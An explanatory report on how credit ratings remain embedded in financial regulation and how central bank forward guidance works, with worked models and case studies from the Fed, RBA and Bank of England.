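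Money market funds once had to keep 97 per cent of their holdings in securities with the top short-term rating. Their boards must now determine that each security "presents minimal credit risks", after considering the issuer's finances, its access to cash, its competitive position and its ability to repay in very bad conditions. American capital rules for banks' holdings of foreign government debt replaced ratings with country risk classifications from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. A committee of export credit agencies, which insure exporters against non-payment, decides these classifications. The OECD does not classify its high-income members, and American banks need no capital against such a country's debt unless it defaults.

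Partnoy also lists many places where ratings remained. Federal statutes still required investment-grade ratings from two agencies for some loans to highway and water projects. In 2016 the Federal Communications Commission adopted a rule that depended on a rating of BBB− or better, six years after Congress had told federal agencies to remove references to ratings from their rules. Section 939A did not apply to state law or investors' own guidelines. In late 2015 CalPERS, the pension fund for California's public employees, restricted the outside rating agencies it would use to Moody's, S&P and Fitch, and based its portfolio limits on their ratings.

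The EU was more cautious. Under its 2013 regulation, banks, insurers and funds may not rely "solely or mechanistically" on ratings, and their supervisors should encourage them to reduce the impact of contracts that refer to ratings. The regulation also set a goal of deleting all regulatory uses of ratings from EU law by 1 January 2020, if suitable alternatives had been found. In 2016 the European Commission concluded that no alternative could fully replace ratings, and the EU's bank capital rules still used them when the 2020 date passed.

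The international Basel standards for banks still use ratings too. Under their standard method, the risk weight on a government's debt is zero for ratings down to AA−, 20 per cent for the A grades and 50 per cent for the BBB grades. But regulators may set a lower weight for debt in a government's own currency, and the EU applies a weight of zero to its members' debt in their own currencies whatever the rating. A euro-area bank using the standard method therefore did not need extra capital for its French bonds when France fell from AA− to A+. This removes one way a downgrade can raise a government's borrowing costs. The drawback is that the rule treats every member's debt as free of risk, although Greece defaulted in 2012.

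### The European Central Bank's threshold

The ECB lends to banks against government bonds if at least one of the agencies it accepts rates them BBB− or above. A bond therefore normally becomes ineligible only when the last of these agencies puts it below that level, and banks then abruptly lose the ability to borrow against it. Suppose a bank has borrowed €90 million from the ECB against Greek bonds worth €100 million. If the bonds become ineligible, the bank must find €90 million elsewhere or provide other collateral. If many banks sell the bonds as a result, Greece's borrowing costs rise and another downgrade becomes more likely.

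On 3 May 2010 the ECB suspended the minimum rating it required for Greek government bonds used as collateral. S&P had lowered Greece below investment grade the week before, but Moody's and Fitch had not yet done so, so the bonds were still eligible. The ECB did the same for Ireland in March 2011 and for Portugal that July. It relied instead on its own view of the rescue programmes these countries had agreed with the EU and the International Monetary Fund. The agencies kept downgrading all three countries, and funds with rating limits still had to sell, but a downgrade no longer stopped banks from borrowing against the bonds.

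It is hard to say how much this helped, because the suspensions came with rescue loans, and the ECB began buying government bonds within days of the first suspension. Greek spreads still rose and Greece still defaulted. But Greek banks had largely lost access to private lenders, so they could have failed much sooner if they had also lost ECB funding.

The suspensions also gave the ECB some of the power it had taken from the agencies. In February 2015, amid doubts about whether a new Greek government would complete its rescue programme, the ECB withdrew the suspension. Greek banks then had to replace much of their ECB borrowing with more expensive emergency loans from their own central bank. The ECB had acted on its own judgement of Greece's prospects, not on a downgrade, and depositors and lenders could react to that judgement as they would to a rating.

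On 22 April 2020, early in the coronavirus pandemic, the ECB promised that bonds eligible as collateral on 7 April would remain eligible even if agencies downgraded them as far as BB. S&P was due to review Italy two days later. It rated Italy BBB, two notches above speculative grade, and left the rating unchanged. The episode suggests that scheduling reviews in advance has a benefit unrelated to how investors trade, because authorities can see when a downgrade might come and remove its automatic effects beforehand.

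GlobalCapital's opinion article *The EU is over-reliant on rating agencies* accepts that private investors may outsource their credit analysis at their own risk, but finds it "less understandable" that the ECB does so. The ECB could grade governments itself, as the Financial Stability Board's principles suggest. But its grades would probably have more influence than any agency's, because the ECB could also decide whether to lend against the bonds. It would also face political pressure from the governments it graded.

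### Unable to replace ratings, or unwilling?

Partnoy blames the regulators, who in his view "thwarted Congress's intent at every turn". He means both the remaining references to ratings and the SEC's decision not to enforce the agencies' new liability for ratings in prospectuses. He notes that Moody's shares rose by about 355 per cent between July 2010, when Dodd-Frank became law, and January 2017, while the S&P 500 rose by about 112 per cent. The rise in Moody's shares shows that the reforms did not ruin the company, but it is weak evidence about regulators' reliance on ratings, because low interest rates also encouraged companies to issue bonds that needed ratings.

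Stellinga (2019) argues in *Why performativity limits credit rating reform* that policymakers could not fix the problem even if they wanted to, because a rating shapes the risk it describes and many possible replacements would do the same. Standardising the agencies' methods or setting up a public agency might make ratings more alike, so that more investors would react in the same way at the same time. Using market prices instead might produce worse results. Stellinga finds that EU policymakers faced these dilemmas and in the end avoided bold reforms.

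Capital rules based on market prices could worsen a sell-off, as the French bond market in autumn 2026 illustrates. The spread over Germany doubled and then narrowed again, while France's ratings stayed the same. A rule based on ratings would have required no extra capital from banks. A rule based on spreads would have required more just as lenders were most nervous, and some banks would have sold French bonds to avoid the requirement. If every 10-point rise in the spread caused sales that added another 6 points, an initial 10-point rise would grow to 25 points. Partnoy recommends market measures partly because they reflect news faster than ratings do, but in a binding rule that speed would also make forced sales start sooner.

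Regulators can avoid this feedback if they accept a cruder replacement for ratings. American capital rules, for example, give most corporate loans the same risk weight of 100 per cent. A fixed weight cannot set off sales, because it doesn't respond to news. Stellinga's argument is therefore strongest against rules that are meant to follow changes in risk. But under a fixed weight, a bank needs as much capital to lend to a strong company as to a weak one, and may prefer the weak one because it pays more interest.

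Feedback does not explain everything Partnoy complains about. The SEC could have enforced liability for prospectuses and named the agencies at fault in its early inspection reports without a better measure of credit risk. But regulators could not repeal the highway and water statutes, and Dodd-Frank did not make CalPERS name three agencies in its guidelines. Partnoy calls reliance on ratings "sticky", meaning that institutions find it hard and costly to stop using them after decades of reliance.

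Mennillo and Sinclair offer a third explanation in *A hard nut to crack*. They think reforms fail because regulators treat ratings as measurements that more data and disclosure can improve, when ratings are judgements that have authority because everybody uses them. They also discuss an argument that closer supervision can increase reliance on ratings, because investors may take it as a sign of official approval.

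Official records could help to show whether regulators were unable to replace ratings, as Stellinga argues, or unwilling, as Partnoy argues. If they were unable, early drafts and internal advice should show officials rejecting alternatives because of feedback, even where no bank or agency had objected. If they were unwilling, the records should show officials dropping workable alternatives after banks or agencies objected.

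The behaviour of banks would be better evidence. Capital rules for American banks no longer use ratings, but those for European banks still do for many corporate bonds. Researchers could compare how the two groups trade the same bond after a downgrade and after a jump in its spread. If American banks sold less than European banks after downgrades, without selling more when spreads rose or taking on riskier borrowers, there would be a workable replacement for ratings and Stellinga's case would be weaker. If they sold more when spreads rose, this would support his warning about market-based measures.

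### Would more agencies weaken each one?

The EU hoped that smaller agencies would challenge the large ones, so it requires a borrower that wants ratings from two or more agencies to consider hiring one with no more than 10 per cent of the market, and to document a decision not to. The duty is weak, and according to Mennillo and Sinclair the three largest agencies still have over 90 per cent of a global market with more than 80 agencies. They argue that concentration is part of what makes ratings useful, because only a few suppliers can provide a central judgement of creditworthiness. Phenomenal World (2022) similarly describes ratings as "a common language", whose value depends on people sharing it.

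How much a new agency weakens the others' influence depends on which rating counts. The table shows how often one agency's grade decides whether a bond passes, assuming each agency independently has a 30 per cent chance of failing it.

| Rating that counts | One agency | Three agencies | Five agencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 100% | 49% | 24% |
| Middle | 100% | 42% | 26% |
| Highest | 100% | 9% | 1% |

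If the lowest of three ratings counts, one agency's grade matters only when both of the others pass the bond, which happens 49 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.7). If the highest counts, it matters only when both of the others fail it, which happens 9 per cent of the time. Real agencies don't decide independently, because they use much the same data and similar methods. If the other agencies copied S&P, S&P would decide every case, however many agencies there were. The choice of rule can also affect what happens to the borrower. In Manso's model, competition leads to the harsh equilibrium if the lowest rating counts and to the lenient one if the highest does.

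The ECB's rule of counting only the highest rating protected Portugal from the low ratings of the three large agencies, but made it dependent on a smaller one. After Portugal's rescue programme ended in 2014, the ECB's suspension of its rating threshold no longer covered the country's bonds, and S&P, Moody's and Fitch all rated Portugal below investment grade. The bonds met the threshold only because DBRS, a Canadian agency, rated Portugal one notch above speculative grade. Until S&P upgraded Portugal in September 2017, a one-notch downgrade by DBRS could have made the bonds ineligible.

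A public rating agency would be a different kind of competitor. The 2013 regulation required the European Commission to report on whether the EU should assess governments' creditworthiness itself or support an agency to do so, but the EU did neither. Governments would be sponsoring their own ratings, so lenders might not believe the favourable ones. Stellinga also worries that an official agency would make ratings more uniform.

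Many African governments complain that the large agencies overstate the risk of lending to them. The African Union has backed plans for an African credit rating agency, but its launch has been delayed more than once. Mennillo and Sinclair cite a study which found that, after the 2008 crisis, the three large agencies rated European states too severely compared with the United States. This finding makes home-country bias plausible, but it does not show that African ratings are too low.

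Under the plans, the agency would be privately owned so that governments would not control their own ratings. Lenders may still suspect that it sympathizes with African borrowers. The 2014 model by Holden and colleagues implies that, if they do, the agency's good ratings would do little to reduce borrowing costs, while its bad ratings might alarm lenders more than bad ratings from S&P.

An African agency is more likely to be useful where it knows more than its rivals, for instance about debt in local currencies or borrowers that the large agencies don't rate. Its influence will also depend on official recognition. When the SEC certified Dominion in 2003, the certification alone moved bond yields. Without similar recognition, an African agency's investment-grade rating would not let a fund buy a bond that Moody's, S&P and Fitch all rate as speculative if the fund's rules count only those three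 agencies.

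## How does a central bank's forecast steer the economy?

A rating agency's influence over a borrower is a side effect of its work, but a central bank publishes forecasts to influence people. There is good evidence that its statements about future interest rates move bond markets. The statements probably affect spending much less than standard models predict, and economists still disagree about what people learn from them.

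### From the policy rate to spending

The policy rate applies to overnight loans, but households and firms usually take out mortgages and business loans that last for years. Instead of making a five-year loan, a lender could lend overnight repeatedly for five years. The five-year rate is therefore roughly the average overnight rate that lenders expect over the period, plus a premium for tying up their money.

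Suppose the policy rate is 4 per cent and lenders expect it to stay there. Ignoring the premium, the five-year rate is also 4 per cent. The central bank then publishes a path for the policy rate of 4 per cent in the first year, 3.5 in the second, 3 in the third and 2.5 in the last two. If lenders believe it, the five-year rate falls at once to the average, 3.1 per cent. A firm that borrows €1 million for five years now pays €9,000 a year less in interest, so some more investments become worthwhile. Share prices tend to rise and the currency tends to weaken, which helps exporters. As spending grows, firms find it easier to raise prices and inflation picks up, even though the policy rate is still 4 per cent.

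In *The Zero Bound on Interest Rates and Optimal Monetary Policy*, Eggertsson and Woodford (2003) call the management of expectations "the key to successful monetary policy at all times". In their view, even a change in the overnight rate matters mainly because of what it signals about later rates.

*Macroeconomic Effects of Federal Reserve Forward Guidance* (Campbell, Evans and colleagues, 2012) examined how bond markets respond to announcements by the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets the policy rate of the US Federal Reserve (the Fed). The paper used the prices of futures contracts, which show what rates investors expect, to separate surprises about the current rate from surprises about later rates. Yields on government and corporate bonds rose when investors came to expect higher rates later, even if the current rate was no surprise.

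A central bank also controls the interest rate it forecasts, whereas a rating agency does not control whether a borrower defaults. The bank can make its rate forecast come true, but only by giving up the freedom to respond to events.

### A forecast or a promise?

In August 2011 the Fed said it expected its policy rate to stay exceptionally low until at least mid-2013, and in January 2012 it changed the date to late 2014. An investor could take the new date as bad news that the Fed expected the economy to be weak for longer, or as a promise to keep rates low even if the economy recovered sooner, which would be a reason to spend more now.

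Campbell and colleagues named the two kinds of forward guidance after Greek stories. Delphic guidance, named after the oracle at Delphi, forecasts the economy and the bank's likely response without committing the bank to anything. Odyssean guidance is a commitment, like that of Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could not follow the Sirens. Delphic guidance can still help by reducing uncertainty, but if it shows people that the central bank is pessimistic, they may spend less, which can cancel some of the benefit of lower expected rates.

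A central bank can make a promise clearer by tying it to economic conditions instead of a date. Charles Evans, who co-wrote the paper and was then president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, proposed that the Fed keep its rate near zero until unemployment fell below 7 per cent or expected medium-term inflation rose above 3 per cent. The unemployment threshold would allow rates to stay low early in a recovery, and the inflation threshold would limit the damage if the Fed had misjudged the economy. The Fed adopted a version with different thresholds in December 2012.

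### Why promise low rates in advance?

A central bank normally fights a slump by cutting its policy rate. It cannot cut much below zero, because people can hold cash, which pays no interest but doesn't lose money either. Eggertsson and Woodford asked what a bank should do when it reaches this limit. They used a model with two equations, in which each period is a quarter of a year:

g_t = E[g_{t+1}] − 0.5 × (i_t − E[π_{t+1}] − n_t)

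π_t = 0.02 × g_t + 0.99 × E[π_{t+1}]

Here g is the output gap (how far output is above or below its normal level, in per cent), i is the policy rate, π is inflation, and E is what people expect. The natural rate n is the interest rate, after inflation, that would keep output at its normal level. In the first equation, people spend more if they expect higher income next quarter or if borrowing is cheap relative to the natural rate. In the second, prices rise faster if output is high or if firms expect inflation.

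In Eggertsson and Woodford's example, the natural rate of interest suddenly falls to −2 per cent a year, and each quarter it has a 10 per cent chance of returning to 4 per cent. A bank that aims for zero inflation cuts its rate to zero, but this is still too high. Output falls 14 per cent below normal and prices fall by 10 per cent a year. Most of the damage comes from expected deflation, which raises the real cost of borrowing. If people kept expecting stable prices, output in the same model would fall only 2.5 per cent below normal.

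A permanent inflation target of 2 per cent would prevent the slump, because an interest rate of zero would then mean a real rate of −2 per cent. But inflation would continue in good times as well. Eggertsson and Woodford find that a temporary promise works better. The bank promises to keep the rate at zero for a while after the natural rate has recovered, and to allow a small boom with some inflation. In a case where the natural rate stays negative for 15 quarters, the best policy is to keep the rate at zero for five quarters longer. People who expect this also expect lower real interest rates and higher incomes, so they spend more during the slump, which prevents most of the fall in output and prices.

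The bank will later want to break its promise, because once the economy has recovered, keeping it means accepting inflation for no further benefit. Economists call such a plan time-inconsistent. If people expect the bank to raise rates early, they won't spend more now, and the promise will fail. Campbell and colleagues point out that a central bank has no equivalent of the rope that bound Odysseus, only its reputation for accuracy and honesty.

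### The forward guidance puzzle

Even if everyone believes the bank's promises, the standard model greatly overstates their effect. Suppose the bank promises to cut its rate by one percentage point for a single quarter and leave it unchanged in every other quarter. Eggertsson and Woodford's equations give the following effect on output today.

| When the cut will happen | Rise in output today |
|---|---|
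| Now | 0.13% |
| In one year | 0.14% |
| In five years | 0.47% |
| In ten years | 3.1% |

A three-month cut ten years away is thus about 25 times as powerful as the same cut today, which is absurd. This happens because the first equation gives income expected next quarter the same weight as income today. The cut raises spending in the quarter when it happens. People expect this and increase their spending by the same amount in the quarter before, and so on back to the present. A more distant cut also leaves more quarters in which output is high and firms raise prices. Since the policy rate stays fixed in the meantime, the expected inflation lowers the real cost of borrowing and raises spending further.

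Marco Del Negro, Marc Giannoni and Christina Patterson named this the forward guidance puzzle in 2012. Alisdair McKay, Emi Nakamura and Jón Steinsson offered one explanation in 2016. Real households may lose their jobs and cannot always borrow, so they keep savings as a precaution and respond much less to a distant rate cut. Other households may not hear the promise, or may not plan that far ahead.

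The puzzle also casts doubt on Eggertsson and Woodford's figures. The compounding that makes a distant promise so powerful in their model also turns a gap of 2.5 per cent into one of 14 per cent, so the model probably exaggerates both the depth of the slump and how much a promise would reduce it. Their argument for commitment can still hold if the effects are weaker.

### Which interest rate should a forecast assume?

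Inflation depends on interest rates, so a central bank has to assume something about its own future rate decisions to forecast it. Banks commonly assume that the policy rate will stay where it is, follow the path investors expect, or follow the path the bank itself expects. Economists have long disagreed about how much a bank should reveal about its future decisions, as Woodford noted in *Central Bank Communication and Policy Effectiveness* (2005).

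An invented example shows how much the choice matters. A central bank has an inflation target of 2 per cent and a policy rate of 4 per cent. It expects inflation in two years to be 3 per cent if the rate doesn't change, and one percentage point lower for each percentage point added to the average rate.

| Assumption | Average policy rate over two years | Inflation forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Constant rate | 4.0% | 3.0% |
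| Investors' expected path | 4.6% | 2.4% |
| Bank's own path | 5.0% | 2.0% |

All three forecasts reflect the same view of the economy, but only the last describes what the bank expects to happen. If the bank publishes the first, raises the rate to 5 per cent and inflation comes out at 2, the one-point difference is not a forecasting error, because the forecast assumed a different rate. *Forecasting for monetary policy* (2025), a study of the Bank of England's forecasts, treats the conditional nature of forecasts as one of the main themes in central bank forecasting.

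The constant-rate forecast is easy to explain and doesn't reveal the bank's plans, but its assumptions can be inconsistent. It assumes that the rate will stay at 4 per cent, but it also uses bond yields and exchange rates, which reflect the rate changes that investors expect.

Using the investors' path removes that contradiction, and the forecast then shows whether the bank agrees with them. In the example, investors can infer from the forecast of 2.4 per cent that they expect too few increases, but they still have to work out how many more the bank wants. If they guess correctly, their path moves to an average of 5 per cent and the next forecast will be on target.

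New Zealand's central bank has published its own interest-rate path since 1997, Norway's since 2005 and Sweden's since 2007. Woodford's *The Case for Forecast Targeting as a Monetary Policy Strategy* describes how such banks base their projections on their own plans for interest rates and use the projections to justify their decisions in public. Such a forecast is self-consistent if people believe it and respond as the bank expects. Its drawbacks are that a committee must agree on a whole path instead of one decision, and that people may mistake the path for a promise.

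The Fed's policymakers each make their own forecast, so they don't have to agree on one. The Fed's dot plot, published since 2012, shows the policy rate each policymaker considers appropriate at the end of each of the next few years. The middle dot and the middle inflation forecast may come from different people, so together they may not match any one policymaker's plan.

### Can a bank steer by other people's forecasts?

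A central bank could try to avoid the problem by watching how much inflation private forecasters and investors expect, and adjusting its interest rate whenever this differs from the target. Bernanke and Woodford's *Inflation Forecasts and Monetary Policy* (1997) showed that this can be self-defeating, because a good private forecast already takes the bank's response into account.

Suppose private forecasters know that rising demand will push inflation from 2 to 3 per cent unless the bank acts. The bank doesn't know this and relies on their forecast. If the forecasters trust the bank to keep inflation at 2 per cent, they forecast 2. The bank then sees no reason to act, and inflation rises to 3. If they forecast 3, the bank raises its rate, inflation stays at 2, and they are wrong again. No forecast is correct if the bank is determined to remove the whole deviation from 2 per cent.

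A bank that reacts less strictly avoids this result, but the more successfully it uses private forecasts to steer inflation, the less it can learn from them. If it lowers inflation by k points for each point by which the private forecast exceeds the 2 per cent target, the forecast that comes true is 2 + 1/(1 + k). If k is 1, forecasters predict 2.5 per cent. If k is 9, they predict 2.1, which is closer to the target but shows only a tenth of the original one-point threat. The bank could work out the full threat from 2.1, but it would have to measure the forecast very precisely. If a survey put the forecast at 2.2 by mistake, the bank would lower inflation by 0.9 points more than necessary.

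Bernanke and Woodford also found that rules based on forecasts are prone to multiple equilibria. They concluded that private forecasts can contain useful information, but that a central bank must ultimately rely on its own explicit model of the economy. With that model, the bank can assess the original threat before taking its own response into account.

A central bank's guidance can make the circularity worse. Morris and Shin (2018), in *Central Bank Forward Guidance and the Signal Value of Market Prices*, point out that central banks use guidance to influence market prices and then use those prices to judge the state of the economy. If investors concentrate on guessing what the bank will do, they give less weight to their own information, and prices reflect less of that information. If bond yields fall after a gloomy forecast, the bank may take this as independent confirmation when investors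 have merely believed the forecast.

### Can people listen too closely?

Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, asked whether better public information could leave people worse off even if everyone interpreted it rationally. For example, a firm setting its price wants it to suit the true state of the economy, θ, but also to be close to other firms' prices. The weight on staying close to others is r, between 0 and 1. Every firm sees the same public signal y, such as a central bank forecast, with precision α, and its own private signal x_i, with precision β.

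A firm that cared only about the truth would weight the two signals by their precision. But the public signal, like a published rating, is also a guide to what the others will do. In equilibrium each firm chooses

a_i = [αy + (1 − r)βx_i] / [α + (1 − r)β]

If the two signals are equally precise and r is 0.8, the public signal gets a weight of 1/(1 + 0.2), or 83 per cent, instead of 50 per cent. Any error in the central bank's forecast then affects prices much more than it should, while the private errors, which differ from firm to firm, have little effect. Unlike the creditors in Carlson and Hale's model, these firms always have only one equilibrium, and the harm comes from following the public signal too closely.

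Morris and Shin measure welfare by how close choices are to the truth, because in their model what one firm gains by guessing the others' choices, another loses. Making the public signal slightly more precise lowers welfare if

β/α > 1 / [(2r − 1)(1 − r)]

and r is above one half. For r = 0.8 the right-hand side is 1/(0.6 × 0.2), so private information must be more than 8.3 times as precise as the public signal.

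Svensson (2006) replied, in a comment also titled *Social Value of Public Information*, that this makes the model an argument for openness. The required ratio is at its minimum of 8 when r is 0.75. Central banks spend far more on collecting and analysing data than any private firm, so a single firm's information is very unlikely to be eight times as precise as theirs.

His reply is convincing about small improvements to a forecast that the bank already publishes. Whether to publish a forecast at all is a separate question, as the table shows for r = 0.8. The average squared error is 1 without a public signal.

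| Precision of public signal, relative to private | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| No public signal | 1.00 |
| 12% | 1.56 |
| 30% | 1.36 |
| 60% | 1.00 |
| 100% | 0.72 |
| 400% | 0.23 |

Once the public signal is more than 12 per cent as precise as people's own information, making it more precise helps them. But they are better off than with no public signal only if it is at least 60 per cent as precise. Svensson gives the formula for this second threshold, β(2r − 1), and notes that a central bank whose information is as precise as people's own always exceeds it. He adds that some public information exists whatever the bank does, so having none isn't a realistic alternative.

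Morris, Shin and Tong (2006) accepted Svensson's conclusions for the original model, but argued that it leaves out mistakes the bank and the public may share, such as a flawed conventional wisdom. In their example the bank has two pieces of information, one containing the shared mistake and one independent of it. It can publish its best estimate from both, or only the independent one, which is less precise. When the shared mistake affects the bank's information twice as strongly as the public's, the average squared error is 0.39 if the bank publishes its best estimate and 0.35 if it publishes only the independent information. Svensson considered it more sensible to assume that the mistake affects the bank's and the public's information equally. Publishing the best estimate is then clearly better, with an error of 0.20.

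*Optimal Policy Intervention and the Social Value of Public Information* (James and Lawler, 2007) lets the central bank act on its information as well as publish it, and finds that this considerably strengthens Morris and Shin's case against disclosure. A bank that can use what it knows to set the right interest rate has less to gain from publishing it. But this assumes that the bank can steer the economy without guidance, which is least true when rates are already at zero. The result also assumes that coordination has no value to society. In other models, which Svensson cites, firms or investors that move together create real benefits, and more public information then raises welfare. None of these models was fitted to data on how strongly firms copy one another, so a particular central bank can't use them to decide how much to publish.

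### Do announcements reveal what the bank knows?

Campbell and colleagues found that when the Fed unexpectedly signaled higher rates between 1994 and 2007, professional forecasters tended to lower their unemployment forecasts for the next three quarters and raise their inflation forecasts. Standard theory predicts that forecasters would instead expect less growth, more unemployment and lower inflation. Campbell and colleagues concluded that forecasters took the surprise as a sign that the Fed knew the economy was stronger than it looked.

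The Fed may well have had such knowledge. *Federal Reserve Private Information and the Behavior of Interest Rates* (Romer and Romer, 1996) compared the Fed's internal inflation forecasts with commercial ones and found that the Fed knew considerably more about future inflation. The forecasts it studied ended in 1991, however, and private forecasters may have caught up since.

Nakamura and Steinsson gave the best-known evidence for this information effect in 2018. To exclude other news, they measured how interest-rate futures moved in the 30 minutes around each scheduled Fed announcement. For each percentage point that a surprise added to the one-year government bond yield, forecasts of growth over the following year rose by about one point, although theory predicts a fall. Actual surprises were far smaller, and one of 0.05 points would raise expected growth by about 0.05 points. In the model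 they fitted to these results, about two-thirds of the movement in real interest rates reflected what people inferred about the economy.

The change in futures prices was measured over half an hour, but the growth forecasts came from a monthly survey. In 2023 Michael Bauer and Eric Swanson argued that this difference in timing explains the puzzle. Suppose forecasters answer the survey on the 3rd of the month, a strong jobs report appears on the 5th, and the Fed raises its rate on the 15th by more than investors expected, because they underestimated how strongly it would react to the report. Growth forecasts are higher in the next survey, but the jobs report caused both the rise in forecasts and the Fed's surprise, and the forecasters may have learned nothing from the Fed.

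Bauer and Swanson tested this by adding economic news published before each announcement to the statistical comparison, and most of the puzzling relationship disappeared. They also asked the forecasters in the survey how they responded to Fed announcements, and the answers gave little support to the information effect. Share prices are further evidence against it, because they usually fall after a surprise rate increase, when they might rise if the increase were good news about the economy. Ben Bernanke and Kenneth Kuttner estimated in 2005 that a surprise cut of a quarter of a percentage point raises share prices by about 1 per cent. This evidence is weaker than the comparison with earlier news, because higher rates reduce the present value of future profits and can push shares down even if investors have also learned something encouraging.

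The information effect is probably small on average, because Bauer and Swanson identified a specific flaw in the earlier comparisons and showed that correcting it removes most of the effect. *Forward Guidance and Macroeconomic Outcomes since the Financial Crisis* (Campbell, Fisher and colleagues, 2017) provides some evidence against their view. It used direct measures of what the Fed knew and the public didn't, and attributed the odd forecast revisions entirely to Delphic guidance. Even if the effect is small on average, it could be large at particular meetings, for instance early in a crisis, when the Fed sees bank data that investors don't.

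The answer affects how a bank should communicate. If people treat an unexpected rate cut as a sign of hidden trouble, they may save more, which weakens the stimulus, so the bank has to explain its view of the economy along with its decision. If Bauer and Swanson are right, investors mainly misjudge how strongly the bank will respond to public news, and the bank could prevent many of the surprises by explaining how it responds.

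## Who holds central banks to account when their guidance proves wrong?

A central bank whose guidance proves wrong pays no fine, and borrowers who relied on it have no realistic claim for damages. Legislatures set the bank's goals and question its leaders, and outside reviewers examine its mistakes. These controls have led several banks to change how they forecast and what they publish, usually years after the error. Central banks are still mostly free to decide how much guidance to give, and in 2026 the Federal Reserve dropped guidance from its policy statements.

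### The standing controls

Every central bank has a legal mandate. Congress has told the Fed to pursue maximum employment, stable prices and moderate long-term interest rates. British law makes price stability the Bank of England's main aim and lets the Treasury define it, currently as 2 per cent inflation. These mandates set economic goals but don't require accurate forecasts. A bank can miss its target because of an oil shock that nobody foresaw, so legislators need other information to tell whether the bank's judgement was at fault.

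| Control | Federal Reserve | Bank of England |
|---|---|---|
| Regular hearings | twice a year, before committees of both houses of Congress | several times a year, before the House of Commons Treasury Committee |
| Votes by name | same day | same day |
| Minutes | after three weeks | same day |
| Full transcripts | after five years | after eight years |
| Letter explaining a missed target | not required | when inflation is above 3 or below 1 per cent |

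The Bank of England adopted its timetable for publishing minutes and transcripts after a 2014 review by Kevin Warsh, a former Fed governor who became its chair in 2026.

When inflation falls below 1 per cent or rises above 3 per cent, the governor of the Bank of England must write to the finance minister to explain why it has missed the target, what the Bank is doing about it and how long that will take. If inflation is still outside that range three months later, the governor must write again. Mervyn King wrote the first letter in April 2007, when inflation reached 3.1 per cent. Because the trigger is fixed, a governor cannot put off explaining. But the trigger depends only on inflation, so the governor does not have to write about misleading interest rate guidance if inflation stays within the range.

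Other rules govern when officials may speak. The Fed's policymakers don't comment on policy from the second Saturday before a meeting until the Thursday after it. This quiet period stops individual members from hinting at a decision the committee hasn't yet made. Officials must protect confidential information at all times. Jeffrey Lacker, the head of the Richmond Fed, resigned in 2017 after admitting that he had discussed such information with an analyst in 2012.

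Central banks also try to release their decisions to everyone at the same moment, because automated traders can profit from a lead of a few seconds. In April 2013 a Fed employee mistakenly emailed the minutes a day early to more than 100 people, some of them at banks, so the Fed published them at 9 a.m. instead of 2 p.m. In 2019 the Bank of England discovered that a supplier had been misusing a backup audio feed of its press conferences to let fast traders hear them before the video arrived.

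Finally, banks and outsiders evaluate past forecasts. The Bank of England has had an Independent Evaluation Office since 2014, and Sweden's parliament hires foreign economists to review its central bank. Most forecasts depend on assumptions about things like energy prices and interest rates, so a fair evaluation first replaces those assumptions with what actually happened. Suppose a bank forecast inflation of 2.5 per cent and the result was 5. If the same model gives 4 per cent with the actual energy prices and interest rates, 1.5 points of the error came from the assumptions and 1 point from the bank's view of the economy.

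### Australia's date of 2024

In February 2021 the Reserve Bank of Australia (RBA) said that it would not raise its policy rate from 0.1 per cent until inflation was sustainably between 2 and 3 per cent, and that it did not expect this before 2024 at the earliest. Strictly, this was a conditional Delphic forecast, but borrowers had some reason to treat the date as a promise. The governor, Philip Lowe, repeated it often, and the RBA was also backing it with bond purchases. Since March 2020 it had promised to buy as many government bonds as necessary to hold the three-year yield at a target, which by February 2021 was 0.1 per cent.

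A central bank needs to buy few bonds to keep such a target while investors believe its guidance. Once they expect earlier rate increases, they want to sell their bonds at the high price the bank has promised, and the bank must either buy most of them or abandon the target. At the end of October 2021, after inflation came in higher than investors had expected, the RBA stopped defending the target, and the yield on its target bond, due in April 2024, jumped to more than 0.7 per cent. Investors would require a yield of 0.7 per cent over two and a half years if they expected a policy rate of 0.1 per cent for the first year and 1.1 per cent for the rest.

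The RBA abandoned the target on 2 November. That month, Lowe still said the data and forecasts did not warrant a rate increase in 2022. The RBA raised the rate in May 2022, and by November 2023 it had reached 4.35 per cent. A household with a variable-rate mortgage of A$500,000 then owed about A$21,000 a year more in interest if its lender had passed on the whole increase.

Lowe told a Senate committee in November 2022 that he was sorry people had acted on the guidance and now regretted doing so. The RBA's review of its own conduct that year found that the end of the yield target had been disorderly and had damaged its reputation, and the bank became more cautious about guidance that mentions dates. The government also appointed three outsiders to review the whole institution. They made 51 recommendations in April 2023 and gave as much attention to who had made the decisions as to the decisions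 themselves. Most of the RBA's board members came from business and had little expertise with which to challenge the governor.

A specialist board took over the RBA's interest-rate decisions in March 2025. It meets eight times a year, down from eleven under the old board, and the governor now holds a press conference after every meeting. The RBA also publishes how many members voted each way but does not name them. The government did not extend Lowe's term when it ended in September 2023, but the treasurer did not present this as a punishment for the guidance. The process took four years from the original statement, and nobody received compensation through it.

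### Britain's threshold

In August 2013 the Bank of England, under its new governor Mark Carney, said it would not consider raising its policy rate from 0.5 per cent until unemployment had fallen to 7 per cent. Unemployment was then 7.8 per cent, and the Bank expected the fall to take until 2016. The guidance would lapse if the Bank forecast inflation of 2.5 per cent or more 18 to 24 months ahead, if people's expectations of inflation became detached from the target, or if low rates threatened financial stability.

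Unemployment fell below 7 per cent within months, because firms hired far more people than the Bank had expected while output per worker hardly grew. In February 2014 the Bank replaced the 7 per cent threshold with vaguer guidance about spare capacity. It cut interest rates once before first raising them in November 2017. Its unemployment forecast was badly wrong, but people who took the guidance to mean that rates would stay low for a long time were right.

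In June 2014 Carney warned that rates could rise sooner than investors expected, but he then sounded less certain when he appeared before the Treasury Committee. Pat McFadden, a committee member, compared the Bank to an "unreliable boyfriend". People still use the phrase about Carney, but the committee could do no more than embarrass him.

### Bernanke's review of the Bank of England

The errors of 2021 and 2022 were more serious. In May 2021 the Bank expected inflation to be about 2.5 per cent at the end of the year. Inflation was 5.4 per cent in December and reached 11.1 per cent in October 2022. The governor, now Andrew Bailey, wrote a series of letters to successive finance ministers. In 2023 the Bank's own board asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Fed, to review its forecasting.

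In April 2024, Bernanke found that the Bank's forecasts had become much less accurate, but that other central banks and private forecasters had made similar errors during the pandemic and the energy shock. He mainly criticised the Bank's methods. Its software was badly out of date, and staff spent so much effort producing the regular forecast that they had little time to question it. He also thought the Bank's main model dealt poorly with supply problems and the financial system.

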